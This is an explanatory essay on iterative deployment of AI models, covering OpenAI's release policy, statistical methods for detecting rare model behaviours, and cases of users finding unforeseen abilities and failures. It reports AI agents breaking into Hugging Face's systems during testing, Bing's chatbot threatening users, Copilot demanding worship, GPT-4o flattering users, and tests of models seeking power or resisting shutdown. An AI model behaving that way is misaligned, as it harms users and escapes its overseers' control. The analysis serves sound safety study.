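# Releasing AI models step by step to discover abilities nobody foresaw

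## What is iterative deployment, and what is it supposed to discover?

Iterative deployment is the practice of releasing a series of AI models, or widening access to one model in steps, and using what the developer observes at each step to decide and improve the next. The term is associated mostly with OpenAI, the American company behind the chatbot ChatGPT, though other developers release models in similar ways. The models are large language models, programs that learn from huge amounts of text to predict how a passage continues and, in the process, pick up many skills nobody set out to teach them. One of OpenAI's several arguments for the practice is that releasing a model to many people is the best way to find out what it can do and what harm it can cause, because laboratory tests miss some abilities and some harms.

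### Terms

A capability is something a model can do under some set of conditions. A model's behaviour is what it does when people use it, and harm is the damage somebody suffers as a result. A release can reveal any of these. In February 2023 Microsoft gave early users a chatbot in its search engine Bing, based on technology developed with OpenAI. Within about a week the chatbot had told a German student that he was a threat to its security and privacy, according to The Washington Post's *Microsoft's AI chatbot might love you or hate you*. The surprise was the chatbot's behaviour, since such a program could obviously compose a threatening sentence. Harm also depends on circumstances that the developer may never see. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), a white paper on governing the most advanced models, gave the example of copywriting, which is useful for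 a company's internal messages and harmful in a propaganda campaign.

An unforeseen capability is something a model can do that its developer had neither predicted nor tested for when it gave people access. Developers miss capabilities partly because finding them takes skill. Elicitation means getting a model to show an ability it has, through prompting, tools or further training. Adding a phrase such as "Let's think step by step" to a question can improve a model's answers, and so can giving it a calculator, a search engine or extra training on examples of the task. A poor test result can therefore mean either that the model lacks the ability or that the testers did not find the right way to elicit it.

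Pre-release testing means the evaluations and expert attempts to provoke harmful behaviour that take place before a developer widens access. A limited release gives access only to a chosen group, such as the developer's own staff, outside evaluators or vetted customers. A public release is open to anyone who signs up or pays, either through a product such as ChatGPT or through a programming interface, which lets other people's software send requests to a model on the developer's machines. As long as the model stays on those machines, the developer can keep records of its use and cut off access.

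Open weights remove that control. Weights are the numbers, set during training, that make up the model. Once anyone can download them, the developer can neither monitor the model's use nor recall it. This can happen after a limited release, even if the developer never intended to make the weights public. In February 2023 Meta let researchers apply for the weights of its model LLaMA, and within a week, as Anderljung and colleagues noted, users had posted them on several websites. The developer may still learn from what people publish about the model, but it cannot use what it learns to change the copies people already have.

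### How the policy developed

In 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a program that could continue a passage of text at some length, and at first withheld the full model for fear of malicious uses. It then released larger and larger versions over the year. OpenAI's *How we think about safety and alignment*, published in March 2025, describes this as an approach the company has since left behind, that of treating AI systems with "outsized caution relative to their apparent power". Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, has disputed that account.

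GPT-3 followed in 2020. OpenAI sold access to it through the company's first API instead of publishing its weights. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, recalled in November 2026 that the team had debated building systems with no contact with reality until they were finished. He found that more frightening, and said he would not want to be responsible for switching on such a system without having tried more controlled versions first. He was speaking some six years after the fact, and his company had just been through a bad summer. Still, his account contains the core of the later policy, which is that developers get no practice with unfinished systems if they wait for a finished one.

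ChatGPT opened to the public on 30 November 2022. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has since called it a "bumbling preview" in an anniversary post quoted in The Free Press Journal's *ChatGPT Turns 4*. OpenAI compared the launch to a Rorschach test, because people in the field saw it as a setback for safety or as a chance to learn, depending on how they expected AI to progress. In its 2023 statement *Our approach to AI safety*, the company wrote that however hard it worked to prevent foreseeable risks, "there is a limit to what we can learn in a lab", so learning from real-world use was a critical part of making systems safer over time. OpenAI's 2025 statement made iterative deployment a formal principle and tied it to a "continuous" view of progress, in which each system is practice for a slightly more useful one.

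Altman restated the case for iterative deployment on 18 November 2026 at the DealBook Summit, a New York Times conference. Two days earlier, California's attorney general had sued OpenAI over an incident in July, when the company's AI agents (models that carry out multi-step tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. Altman called the incident a complete mistake. He still described iterative deployment as the only known way to make the technology safe, because some risks emerge only when a system is used in the outside world, according to Infobae's *Ojalá lo de Hugging Face no hubiese pasado* (2026). IT之家, a Chinese technology site, described the strategy as releasing in stages, watching for risks in real settings and improving.

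Another Chinese account, 凤凰网's *奥特曼：必须平衡AI安全与发展，没法让所有人满意* (2026), reports that Altman counted the break-ins themselves among the lessons of a learning process. That stretches the idea of iterative deployment considerably, because OpenAI had not yet decided to release the agents. They were being tested in July, and the attorney general alleges that OpenAI failed to contain experimental systems, an allegation OpenAI disputes, according to TheWrap's *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe*. The incident shows that developers can learn from what a system does in the real world, but it is weak evidence about public release, since anything OpenAI learned came from a test that went wrong and affected outsiders.

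At the same event Altman said that "more caution, not less caution, is warranted". Twelve days later he, Brockman and OpenAI published an essay, *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposed that developers show sufficient safeguards before their models pass successive capability thresholds. This is in slight tension with the remarks at DealBook, because it asks for evidence of safety in advance. The two positions are consistent if the purpose of release is to catch what the advance evidence misses, which is a more modest aim than making the technology safe.

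### Three claims in one sentence

In its 2025 statement, OpenAI said that iterative deployment helps it understand safety and misuse better, gives society time to adapt, and puts the benefits of AI into people's hands. Each of these reasons could hold even if the others failed. A school that has had a year to get used to chatbots has had that time to adapt whether or not OpenAI learned anything from it. Any release, gradual or sudden, brings benefits, so that reason alone would favor releasing models faster and more widely. Digital Watch's *Keynote-Sam Altman*, a summary of a speech about India, also groups iterative deployment with Altman's belief that AI will develop unpredictably and that many people must therefore help shape the outcome.

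Of these claims, this account examines only the one about learning, which is the one that a record of discoveries can support or undermine. Adaptation and benefits may well justify a release that taught the developer nothing, but the developer would then have to say openly that they were the justification.

In its 2023 statement, OpenAI wrote that it could not predict all the beneficial ways people would use its technology, or all the ways they would abuse it. At DealBook, Altman talked about risks in general. Unforeseen uses and general risks are not quite the same as unforeseen capabilities. Evidence that people find surprising uses for a model's known abilities does not yet show that they uncover unknown ones. For example, when fraudsters use a model's well-known ability to write fluent prose for a new kind of scam, the developer learns something about fraudsters but little about the model.

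### The argument in six premises

OpenAI has not published each step of its argument that public release is the best way to discover what tests miss, but the argument needs something like the following steps.

1. Tests cannot cover everything. Anderljung and colleagues call exhaustive testing "nearly impossible", given the vast set of tasks at which a general-purpose model might excel. A model's abilities can also grow after testing, when customers train it further or connect it to new tools.

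2. Many users reveal more than a few testers. They bring purposes, languages and prompting tricks that no test plan contains. The white paper credits users with "significant creativity" in drawing out abilities that exceeded developers' expectations. Several of its authors worked at OpenAI, so it is not wholly independent support.

3. The developer learns what the users find. People who stumble on something amusing tend to post it, whereas people who stumble on something profitable or criminal have a reason to keep quiet. The time between the first use of an ability and the developer's learning of it is the detection delay, and harm can accumulate for as long as it lasts.

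4. The early harms are bearable. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor of psychology and neuroscience at New York University, complained during the Bing affair that companies were "using the public as subjects in an experiment". A defender of early release can accept the description and reply that the damage is small and reversible enough to be worth the knowledge. That reply is an estimate of damage, made before anyone has seen it.

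5. The lessons carry over to the next model. Here the hope is that a dangerous ability will have a precursor, a weaker and less harmful form in an earlier model or at an earlier stage of access, so that the developer can prepare. OpenAI itself cautioned in 2025 that insights from earlier models or different training methods are "useful but not definitive" for future systems.

6. Narrower access would teach the developer less. If a few thousand vetted users would find the same things, there is no need to involve the public in order to learn them. OpenAI has left room for this possibility: it wrote in 2025 that where risks became unacceptable it might deploy into constrained environments or restrict a model to trusted users.

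OpenAI's public statements mostly defend the first two of these premises. A company can surely learn only so much in a lab, and few critics deny it. But this establishes only that testing is incomplete. Justifying a release open to everyone also requires the remaining premises, which can fail in different ways. If the developer never hears about what users find, the public bears the harm and nobody learns from it. If the developer learns something that does not apply to the next model, it may become more confident without becoming any safer. And if narrower access would work as well, the developer gains real knowledge, but the public bears more harm than was necessary to get it.

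The evidence for the last premise is the easiest to read too much into. Anderljung and colleagues wrote that iterative deployment "to subsets of users" had been a key catalyst for understanding what models can and cannot do, but "subsets of users" could mean a limited release as easily as a public one.

### Amodei's million people

The best-known version of the claim came from Dario Amodei, who was OpenAI's vice president of research before he left to co-found Anthropic, a competitor that makes the Claude models. At a conference on generative AI in February 2023, he said that some of a model's abilities come to light only once its developer has released it to a million people. He drew on OpenAI's experience with GPT-3. The company had noticed some unexpected skills during training, and it learned of another from a user's tweet after release.

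The remark comes from a Washington Post report on the Bing chatbot, published online on 16 February 2023 and originally titled *Microsoft's AI chatbot is going off the rails* (De Vynck, Lerman and Tiku, 2023). The report also included a second half of the remark, which is quoted less often. In it, Amodei worried that he could make a model that was very good at cyberattacks and "not even know that I've made that". Anderljung and colleagues quoted the sentence about a million people in a footnote, next to OpenAI's 2023 statement, to support the value of deploying to users. They left the worry about cyberattacks out of the footnote, although hidden dangerous abilities are one of the main subjects of their paper.

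Amodei's million looks like a figure of speech. The Washington Post reported no count behind it, and the same article describes a discovery that took far fewer people. A handful of journalists, researchers and business analysts with early access exposed the Bing chatbot's hostile behaviour, at a stage when Microsoft put the number of people who had used it in the thousands. That behaviour turned up in long conversations, so it was easier to find than an ability that only a rare kind of expert would think to try. Amodei may have been right about the order of magnitude for those rarer abilities, but a small group of the right experts might find them sooner than a million people chosen only for their interest in a chatbot.

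His remark as a whole doesn't imply a particular policy. A developer that can find an ability only by releasing the model has a reason to release it, but if that ability is skill at cyberattacks, some of the million people who get access may want to use it. In late 2026, Amodei himself favored a much stricter approach than release and observation. He wanted public agencies or licensed third parties to test models and to have the power to block their training or deployment, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas*.

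Critics of the policy worry that some abilities may be dangerous on first use, meaning that the first serious misuse or malfunction does so much harm, or such lasting harm, that it outweighs anything the developer learns from it. The developer would then discover the ability through the kind of disaster that gradual release was meant to prevent.

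## Why would many users find what testers miss?

Amodei may not have meant his million people literally, but simple arithmetic supports his point. If a behaviour is rare enough, a small test will probably miss it, but a large public will almost certainly run into it. This is the second premise of the argument for public release. Ecologists and software engineers worked out most of the relevant statistics long before chatbots were released to the public. Their results support the premise, with some large qualifications.

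### The chance of seeing a rare behaviour

Suppose that a model shows some behaviour in a fraction p of its answers, and that every prompt (the text a person sends to the model) is an independent trial, like the roll of a die. A single prompt fails to bring out the behaviour with probability 1 − p. All of N prompts fail with probability 1 − p multiplied by itself N times, or (1 − p)^N. The chance of seeing the behaviour at least once is therefore

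1 − (1 − p)^N

If a behaviour appears in one in a million prompts, a team that tries 10,000 prompts has about a 1% chance of seeing it even once. Users who send ten million prompts have a chance of over 99.99%, and on average they will see it ten times.

| How often the behaviour occurs | 10,000 prompts | 10 million prompts | 1 billion prompts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Once in a thousand answers | over 99.99% | practically certain | practically certain |
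| Once in a million answers | 1% | over 99.99% | practically certain |
| Once in a billion answers | 0.001% | 1% | 63% |

If a behaviour appears in a fraction p of answers, the chance of seeing it at least once in N prompts is close to N × p as long as N is well below 1/p, so doubling the prompts roughly doubles the chance. The chance reaches about 63% at N = 1/p, then rises more slowly towards 100%. By the same rough reasoning, the Bing chatbot's hostility was probably far more common than one answer in a million, because it came to light when only thousands of people had used the chatbot.

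A developer can get a large N without the public by having a program write ten million prompts, paying only for the computing time. But p depends on the prompts as well as on the model, and a behaviour that never occurs in response to those ten million prompts may be common when, for example, people paste in their tax returns. The public sends both more prompts than a test team and different ones, but the formula covers only the advantage of sending more.

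### What a clean test rules out

Testers usually have to estimate the rate of bad outcomes from a test in which none occurred. If they ran n prompts and the true rate were 3/n, the chance of seeing no bad outcomes would be (1 − 3/n)^n, which is about 5% for large n. At any higher rate, they would have seen at least one bad outcome more than 95% of the time, so they can be 95% confident that the true rate is no more than about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three.

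If testers run 10,000 prompts and never see a behaviour, it could still occur in up to 3 out of 10,000 answers. At a billion prompts a day, that would be 300,000 occurrences a day. The true number might also be zero, and the testers cannot tell the difference from this test. To lower the limit to one occurrence a day, they would need to run about three billion prompts without seeing the behaviour.

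Engineers who build aircraft and nuclear plants faced this problem long ago. The most often quoted requirement for civil airliners was fewer than one catastrophic failure condition per billion hours of operation. Even at that rate, a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years would have about a 10% chance of at least one such failure. The official figure left out software faults, an exemption that Littlewood and Strigini (1993) considered unreasonable in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*. They showed that testing could not demonstrate such a low failure rate for complex software.

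Their argument uses Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with some belief about the failure rate and revises it as evidence comes in. Take an observer with no prior opinion, who watches a program run for a time t₀ without failing. The probability that it will run for a further time t without failing is then

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

If t equals t₀, the probability is one half, so a system that has run for a thousand hours without failure has even odds of running for another thousand. To give it even odds of running for another billion hours, the observer would have to watch it run without failure for a billion hours, or about 114,000 years.

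The same reasoning applies to prompts. If ten thousand test prompts come back clean, there is an even chance that the next ten thousand will too, and a service that handles a billion prompts a day receives ten thousand in less than a second.

An observer who already has good reason to trust the program can do better. Littlewood and Strigini considered several possible reasons, including a developer's good record. If a method has succeeded in all of n previous projects and the observer knows nothing else about it, the expected probability that it will succeed again is (n + 1)/(n + 2). For an AI developer with ten harmless releases, the chance that the eleventh will do harm is therefore one in twelve. Even this is optimistic, because the formula assumes that all the releases are alike, and developers usually release a new model because it is different from the last.

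They were no more hopeful about combining different kinds of evidence. In one of their worked examples, someone who needs to believe that a system typically runs for a million hours between failures, but will test it for only a thousand, must more or less believe this before testing starts. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* notes that the 2010 edition of IEC 61508-7, part of an international safety standard, also recognises how hard it is to demonstrate ultra-high reliability by this sort of testing.

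One argument for wide release is that many users together run software for far longer than a tester can. Littlewood and Strigini accepted that statistics from many copies in use had shown some products to be very reliable. They also cited older data on some large software systems, in which about a third of the faults each caused an error only once in every 5,000 years of running. A tester with one machine would almost certainly never meet such a fault. If 5,000 customers ran the software around the clock, one of them would meet it about once a year.

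Wide use is the only direct way to learn about very low failure rates, but users are exposed to the failures before anyone learns how common they are. Even wide use isn't conclusive. The American telephone switch, cited as an example of a highly reliable product, reportedly stayed within a limit of three minutes of downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

### Estimating how much nobody has seen

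The rule of three works for behaviours that testers are watching for, which excludes unforeseen capabilities. It would be useful to estimate how many of these remain without knowing what they are. Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good developed a method for this while breaking German ciphers in the Second World War, and ecologists use it to estimate how many species they have yet to find in a forest.

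Suppose testers hold 1,000 conversations with a model and sort them by the kind of behaviour the model shows. Most kinds appear many times, but seven appear only once. The Good–Turing estimate of the chance that the next conversation will show a new kind is the number of kinds seen exactly once divided by the number of conversations, which here is 7/1,000, or 0.7%. The testers should therefore expect to hold about 140 more conversations before they see a new kind of behaviour.

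This works because a conversation picked at random from the 1,000 can stand in for the next one to arrive. It would look new only if none of the others were of the same kind, which is true of seven conversations.

In *STADS*, Böhme (2018) brought the method to software testing by applying it to fuzzing, in which a program called a fuzzer feeds another program enormous numbers of semi-random inputs to see what breaks. He defined a "species" as the path an input takes through the tested program's code, together with whether that program crashes.

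In one example, Böhme ran a popular fuzzer against a library that many web browsers use to read images. After 12 hours, the fuzzer had tried 63.6 million inputs and 447 paths had turned up exactly once, so the chance that the next input would find a new path was about 7 in a million. After 24 hours, it had tried 124.8 million inputs and only 95 paths had still been seen just once, which put the chance at about 8 in ten million. The expected wait for a new path had grown from a minute and a half to fifteen minutes. The fuzzer had found no crashes, but because a crash would have counted as a new species, 8 in ten million was also an upper limit on the chance that the next input would cause one, which is much more informative than reporting only that no crashes were found.

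A related formula estimates the number of unseen species by squaring the number seen once and dividing by twice the number seen twice. In the example with 1,000 conversations, this gives 49/10, or about five unseen kinds of behaviour. These estimates are rough. For the image library, Böhme's figures imply an estimated total of about 6,370 paths after twelve hours and about 5,200 after a day. After a week the estimate was 5,408, and the fuzzer had found 5,392 of them.

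The method's estimates cover only the inputs that this fuzzer could generate from the files it started with. They leave out any path that needs another kind of input, rather than treating it as unlikely. Similarly, a low Good–Turing estimate from a team testing an AI model would be reassuring only about the sort of prompts that team writes.

The other limit is that discovery can suddenly speed up. Ten minutes into the image-library run, the fuzzer had reached 70.5% of the code, and extrapolation predicted 71.7% after another five minutes. The actual figure was 83.3%. Böhme attributed the jump to the way the fuzzer adapts. It keeps any input that reaches new code and makes variations on it, so one find can lead to many others. People do something similar when somebody posts a clever prompt and thousands of others modify it.

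In *Fuzzing*, Böhme and Falk (2020) studied how many more bugs additional machines would find, which is equivalent to asking how much more a bigger crowd would find. They used more than four years of computing time on almost 300 open-source programs. Finding the same bugs twice as fast took only twice as many machines, but each additional bug found in the same time required multiplying the number of machines again.

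In their hypothetical example, Google has stopped finding bugs with 25,000 machines, so it uses 100 times as many for a month, finds five new critical bugs and fixes them. According to their rule, an attacker who then ran twice as many machines as Google's larger fleet would have at most about a 15% chance of finding another, and an attacker with 100 times as many as that fleet would find at most five.

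The detection formula explains why. The chance of finding any one bug stays near zero until the number of trials approaches 1/p, where p is the chance that a single trial finds it, and then rises quickly to near certainty. If bugs vary enormously in how rare they are, each doubling of the trials finds only the bugs whose 1/p has just come within reach. Böhme and Falk pointed out that this pattern fails if all the bugs are equally rare or if only one exists.

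Nobody has shown that the unforeseen abilities of language models follow the same pattern, but we can estimate the scale by assuming that they do and that each tenfold step in rarity contains the same number of abilities. Testers who try 10,000 prompts cover four such steps, and a public that tries ten billion covers another six. The public would therefore find one and a half times as many new abilities as the testers had found, using a million times as many prompts. These might well include the abilities that matter most. The first small group of users would still learn much more per prompt than the millions who come later, and however many people try the model, they would still miss some abilities because they are too rare.

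### What the formulas leave out

Prompts aren't independent trials, though the calculations so far have treated them as if they were. Ten million prompts might come from 100,000 people who sent 100 each. Suppose a behaviour appears only for one person in a million, perhaps someone who writes in an uncommon dialect. The chance of seeing it then depends on the number of people. The chance that the group includes at least one such person is about 10%, compared with the chance of over 99.99% calculated for ten million independent prompts. Having more people also helps less if they all ask for similar things, such as help with the same homework.

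Littlewood and Strigini discussed experiments in which separate teams wrote their own versions of a program, hoping the versions would fail on different inputs. Running several versions together improved reliability, but by much less than if the failures had been independent, because the teams made similar mistakes and some inputs were hard for everybody. Testers have the same problem, possibly in a worse form, so hiring a second test team with the same training as the first will probably not double what a developer finds.

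However, the lack of independence can help when users share what they find. Böhme and Falk ran 32 fuzzers side by side and found that they did much better when they shared useful inputs. Without sharing, they did little better than 32 fuzzers that could not learn from their own results at all. A public that trades prompts on forums is more like the fuzzers that shared, at least for the discoveries people choose to post.

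Some abilities take skill or tools to elicit. Suppose an ability appears in 1% of attempts by people with a particular expertise and never for anyone else. Three hundred attempts by these experts have a 95% chance of revealing it. If one prompt in a million comes from such an expert, the ability appears on average once in a hundred million prompts, and ten million prompts from the general public have only about a 10% chance of revealing it. The formula still holds, but sampling the public at random is a very inefficient way to reach the few people who can elicit the ability.

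Security researchers made much the same objection when Böhme and Falk asked for reactions to their findings on Twitter. Several replied that it made more sense to build a better fuzzer than to buy more machines. One of them, Cornelius Aschermann, noted that better techniques can reduce the effort needed to find a bug by orders of magnitude.

Finally, somebody has to recognise the ability when it appears. A fuzzer has no trouble with this, because a crash is a crash and software can log it automatically. Surprising abilities in a language model are often much less obvious. If a model gives a student a correct and original answer to a hard question in chemistry, the student may take it for something out of a textbook. Let r be the chance that the person who sees the behaviour realises that it is remarkable. The chance of at least one recognised sighting is

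1 − (1 − p × r)^N

If only one user in a thousand would recognise the one-in-a-million behaviour, the chance of discovering it in ten million prompts drops from over 99.99% to about 1%. The test team had the same chance with 10,000 prompts, provided the testers recognise everything they see. In this example, low recognition cancels the public's thousandfold advantage in numbers. The developer's chance of learning about the behaviour is even lower if some users who notice it don't report it.

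These numbers are made up, and nobody has good measurements of p or r for undiscovered abilities, but they illustrate what the premise depends on. A large public is best at finding behaviour that is rare, easy to trigger by accident and obvious to anyone who sees it, such as a chatbot threatening its user. Its advantage over testers shrinks, and may vanish, when an ability takes expertise to bring out or recognise. Many of the abilities that worry safety researchers, in biology or computer intrusion, are more like this.

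### Forecasting rare behaviour from a small sample

If small tests could predict what will happen at scale, developers would have less need to release a model to find out. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), most of whom worked at Anthropic, tried to make such predictions. They started from the problem described above, that a test set contains hundreds or thousands of queries, whereas models in public use answer billions a day.

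Their main idea was to get more out of each test query than a pass or a fail. A model answers the same query differently each time, so a query that it refuses today has some small chance of getting a harmful answer on another attempt. Jones and colleagues called this the query's elicitation probability. If the queries have the probabilities p₁, p₂ and so on up to pₙ, the chance of at least one harmful answer is

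1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − pₙ)

which is the detection formula again with a separate p for every query. A few unusually effective queries often account for most of the risk, so the forecast depends on how effective the best query will be among the many that nobody has tried yet.

For this they turned to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with record highs. The procedure goes roughly as follows.

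1. Choose a behaviour, and a rule for deciding whether an answer shows it.
2. Measure the elicitation probability p of every query in the test set.
3. Convert each p into a score, −log(−log p), which spreads out the very small probabilities.
4. Take the ten highest scores and plot each against the logarithm of the fraction of queries that score at least as high. If the theory applies, the points lie close to a straight line.
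5. Extend the line. A test with 1,000 queries shows how quickly p rises between the top 1% of queries and the top 0.1%, and the line then gives an estimate for the top 0.001%, which is roughly the best query in 100,000.

The researchers tested this forecasting method on requests for instructions for making 10 dangerous chemicals and 9 biological substances. Another model wrote 100,000 queries for each substance, so the researchers could make a forecast from a small sample and check it against the rest. When they used 900 queries to forecast the risk at 90,000 queries, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

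Across all the sample sizes they tried, 72% of the forecasts for the single most effective query were that close. The average error was larger, at 1.7 orders of magnitude (a factor of about 50), so some forecasts must have missed very badly. The method was too optimistic in about 34% of cases. A simpler method, which fitted a standard bell curve to all the scores instead of using the extremes, was too optimistic in 72% of cases.

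Most of these tests measured the probability of one exact sentence, which a computer can calculate directly. In a smaller, more realistic test, Jones and colleagues sampled whole answers from Claude 3.5 Haiku and checked them for a keyword that suggested useful instructions. They correctly predicted three times out of four whether the best query would succeed more than half the time. The method also did well on multiple-choice questions about whether a model would seek power or resist being switched off, although a model's answers to such questions may be a poor guide to what it would do in a real situation.

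A forecast within a factor of ten is useful to a developer because it can separate a risk that will probably never materialise from one that will turn up in the first week, without harming the public. It also weakens the argument from scale, since some behaviour too rare to appear in a test can still be predicted from the test.

It is less clear how far the forecasts can be extended. Jones and colleagues never extrapolated by more than about a thousand times, because checking a forecast for billions of queries would have meant generating billions of queries. They expected the method to work at larger scales, which would require only slightly more extrapolation on the graph. But going from a thousand queries to a billion is a millionfold increase, and the effect of any error in the line's slope grows as the line is extended.

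Jones and colleagues also drew the test queries and the "deployment" queries from the same source. They acknowledged that real users may ask for different things and that people with bad intentions change their approach when the first one fails, and they suggested building test sets from past usage or small-scale trials. Developers can also search deliberately for prompts or extra training that bring out a behaviour, as skilled testers already do. Jones and colleagues warned that such searches sometimes turn up cases too odd to occur in practice, and that they miss real ones when developers look in the wrong place.

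The method can't replace users in finding unforeseen capabilities, because someone first has to choose which behaviour to look for. Jones and colleagues could estimate how often a model would explain how to make chlorine gas because they had thought of chlorine gas. Good–Turing estimation doesn't need a list of behaviours, only some way of sorting conversations into kinds. A developer could apply it to a sample of real use to estimate how quickly new kinds are still appearing. The developer would then know roughly how many surprises to expect, but would still have to wait for someone to find them.

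## What have users found that developers had not?

The record of users' discoveries is short enough to review case by case, and the table lists seven. Only the last dates from 2025. The other six concern models that their developers have since replaced, and none of the seven involves AI agents. The table leaves out episodes that mainly concern how quickly a developer notices trouble, such as GPT-4o's flattery of its users in 2025.

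Users have discovered new abilities, failures (behaviour the developer did not want) and new uses for abilities the developer already knew about. The table's last column is a judgement, and the reasons for it are given below the table.

| Case | Who found it | How soon | What the developer already knew | Kind | Would a few hundred people have found it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 writes code for web pages (2020) | A programmer | During a private trial | GPT-3 could write simple Python | Ability | Yes |
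| GPT-3 solves sums when led through the steps (2020) | Hobbyists, some of them playing a text game | Within about two months | GPT-3 usually failed such sums when asked directly | Ability | Probably, with patience |
| Customers use GPT-3 for medical spam and racist role play (2020–22) | OpenAI's own monitoring | Within two years | OpenAI expected political disinformation | Use | Probably not |
| Bing's chatbot threatens and insults people (2023) | Journalists, researchers and others with early access, and perhaps a user in India before them | About a week | Earlier chatbots had misbehaved in public | Failure | Yes |
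| gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct plays good chess (2023) | A skilled hobbyist | The same day | Unclear | Ability | Yes |
| Microsoft's Copilot demands worship (2024) | A Reddit user | Unclear | Bing's chatbot had made threats a year earlier | Failure | Perhaps not with the same prompt |
| o3 works out where a photo was taken (2025) | Users of X | One day | OpenAI had advertised o3's skill with images | Use | The ability, yes; its popularity, no |

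### New abilities

Amodei based his remark about a million people on GPT-3, but the details don't fit that figure well. OpenAI noticed during training that the model could speak Italian and write Python, and learned from a tweet that it could make websites in JavaScript. GPT-3 began as a private beta for a limited group, although The Washington Post described the tweet as coming after a public release. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (March 2022) gives GPT-3 as an example of starting with a small user base. Other people had to join a waiting list, which OpenAI had ended only shortly before publishing that account.

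The tweet was probably by Sharif Shameem. His experiments appear in *GPT-3*, a long record of early work with the model by Gwern, a pseudonymous writer with beta access. Shameem asked for things like five buttons, each with a random colour and a number from 1 to 10. GPT-3 replied with code in JSX, a notation for building web pages with JavaScript, and the code often worked or needed only small repairs.

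Shameem's demonstration was striking, but it extended an ability that OpenAI already knew about. In *Improving AI* (2023), a conversation with the investor Midha, Amodei recalled being surprised that GPT-3 could program in Python when nobody had worked on it. Only between 0.1% and 1% of the text that OpenAI had scraped from the web was Python. A scrape that picks up Python will almost certainly pick up JavaScript too, so OpenAI could have listed the programming languages in its data and tried each of them. The homepage for the beta also featured code completion among its examples.

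Step-by-step prompting is a better argument for giving outsiders access. OpenAI's paper on GPT-3 had reported that the model failed at most simple arithmetic, such as multiplication. According to Gwern's *NN Inner Monologue*, beta users and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game with a mode that ran on GPT-3, discovered in July 2020 that they could get the model to solve such problems by writing a dialogue in which a character worked through them one step at a time. OpenAI had therefore tested for this ability and wrongly concluded that GPT-3 mostly lacked it.

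Gwern explains the improvement with a simple model. If a problem takes n steps, GPT-3 gets each step right with probability P, and one mistake ruins the answer, then the chance of a correct answer is Pⁿ. With five steps, 90% accuracy per step gives about a 59% chance of success, and 99% accuracy gives about 95%. Breaking a problem into easier steps raises P, and a small rise in P makes a large difference. Gwern also speculates that GPT-3 could use its written steps as a substitute for the separate working memory it lacked. GPT-3 had learned to imitate writers on the web, who rarely show their working, so it did not show its own unless asked.

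One of the hobbyists, Zachary Robertson, described his method in *You can probably amplify GPT3 directly*. To get GPT-3 to add up a list of numbers, he first asked it to explain how to do this in two steps. He then ran two copies of the game, one to pick out the first number in the list and the other to keep a running total. This worked for small sums, but GPT-3 struggled with large ones. Robertson thought any patient person with an hour to spare could repeat his results, but comments under the post suggest this was optimistic. One writer had almost given up several times while looking for the right prompts, and another pasted Robertson's opening question into the game and got nothing as useful.

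*Prompt Programming for Large Language Models* (Reynolds and McDonell, 2021) credits Robertson and a Twitter user called KaryoKleptid with early experiments of this kind. Matuschak notes in *Chain-of-thought reasoning* that the paper that gave the technique its usual name, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, came 19 months after the GPT-3 paper. He takes the delay as a sign that nobody may be able to evaluate a model's abilities reliably before public release.

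The delay is also a problem for defenders of release. Enthusiasts had been discussing the trick openly for most of those 19 months, and Gwern counts several groups that "rediscovered" it. Hobbyists found the ability within weeks, but their finding took more than a year to become established research, and it isn't clear that more users would have shortened that second step.

OpenAI's first tests also underestimated GPT-3 in subjects other than arithmetic. GPT-3 had scored worse than chance on a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences, but better prompts raised its score above 70%. Reynolds and McDonell found that GPT-3 translated from French better when given a simple request with no examples than with OpenAI's method, which supplied ten worked examples. Gwern's rule for such cases is that "sampling can prove the presence of knowledge but not the absence". By this rule,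 a model may have an ability that neither a test team nor a million users have found.

Users can also underestimate a model. After ChatGPT opened to the public, people posted funny videos of it making illegal chess moves, and many viewers concluded that it could not play. *Chess as a case study in hidden capabilities in ChatGPT* argued that it could play at around 1000 Elo if prompted correctly. On the Elo scale, which rates chess players, 1000 is roughly a beginner and 1800 a strong club player.

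On 18 September 2023 OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct, a model that continues a text and follows instructions but is not a chatbot. That evening Slatton (2023) reported that it played chess at around 1800 Elo. It beat the chess program Stockfish at a setting rated 1700, lost respectably at one rated 2000 and never tried an illegal move. Slatton had earlier built a similar test for GPT-4, expecting about 1000 Elo, and had announced that GPT-4 could not play chess. He now blamed that failure on the extra training that turns a language model into a chatbot. Four days after his post, Carlini (2023) wrote in *Playing chess with large language models* that until that week only models explicitly designed for games had played chess well.

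It is unclear whether any of this surprised OpenAI. In December 2023, its researchers disclosed that GPT-4's training data included chess games, but only those by players rated 1800 or higher. Somebody at OpenAI had therefore thought about chess enough to filter the games. If gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct learned from a similar collection, its rating of about 1800 is not surprising. Willison (2024), a programmer and blogger, later pointed out this filter and gave the data as the reason no other company's models had yet shown any talent for chess. As with JavaScript, the contents of the training data would have been a good clue to what to test.

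Researchers disagree about how far developers could predict new abilities from smaller models. Bowman (2023) argued in *Eight Things to Know about Large Language Models* that many important behaviours emerge unpredictably as developers spend more on training. Three-digit addition was a common example, since models seemed to jump from failure to success once they reached a certain size. Researchers at Stanford replied in 2023 that the jump came from marking each answer as either right or wrong. When they gave credit for each correct digit, performance rose smoothly, and they could use the curve to predict the jump. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, notes in a review of the dispute that the Stanford researchers devised this marking method only after others had seen the jump.

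### New failures

Bing's chatbot told Kevin Roose, a New York Times columnist, that it loved him. Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, later told Roose that such things "would be impossible to discover in the lab". Microsoft's *The new Bing & Edge*, an account of the first week of testing, made a similar claim about the whole product. Microsoft had found that in sessions of 15 or more questions, the chatbot could become repetitive or be provoked into a tone the company had not intended. The company thought that the model lost track of which question it was answering and tended to copy the user's tone.

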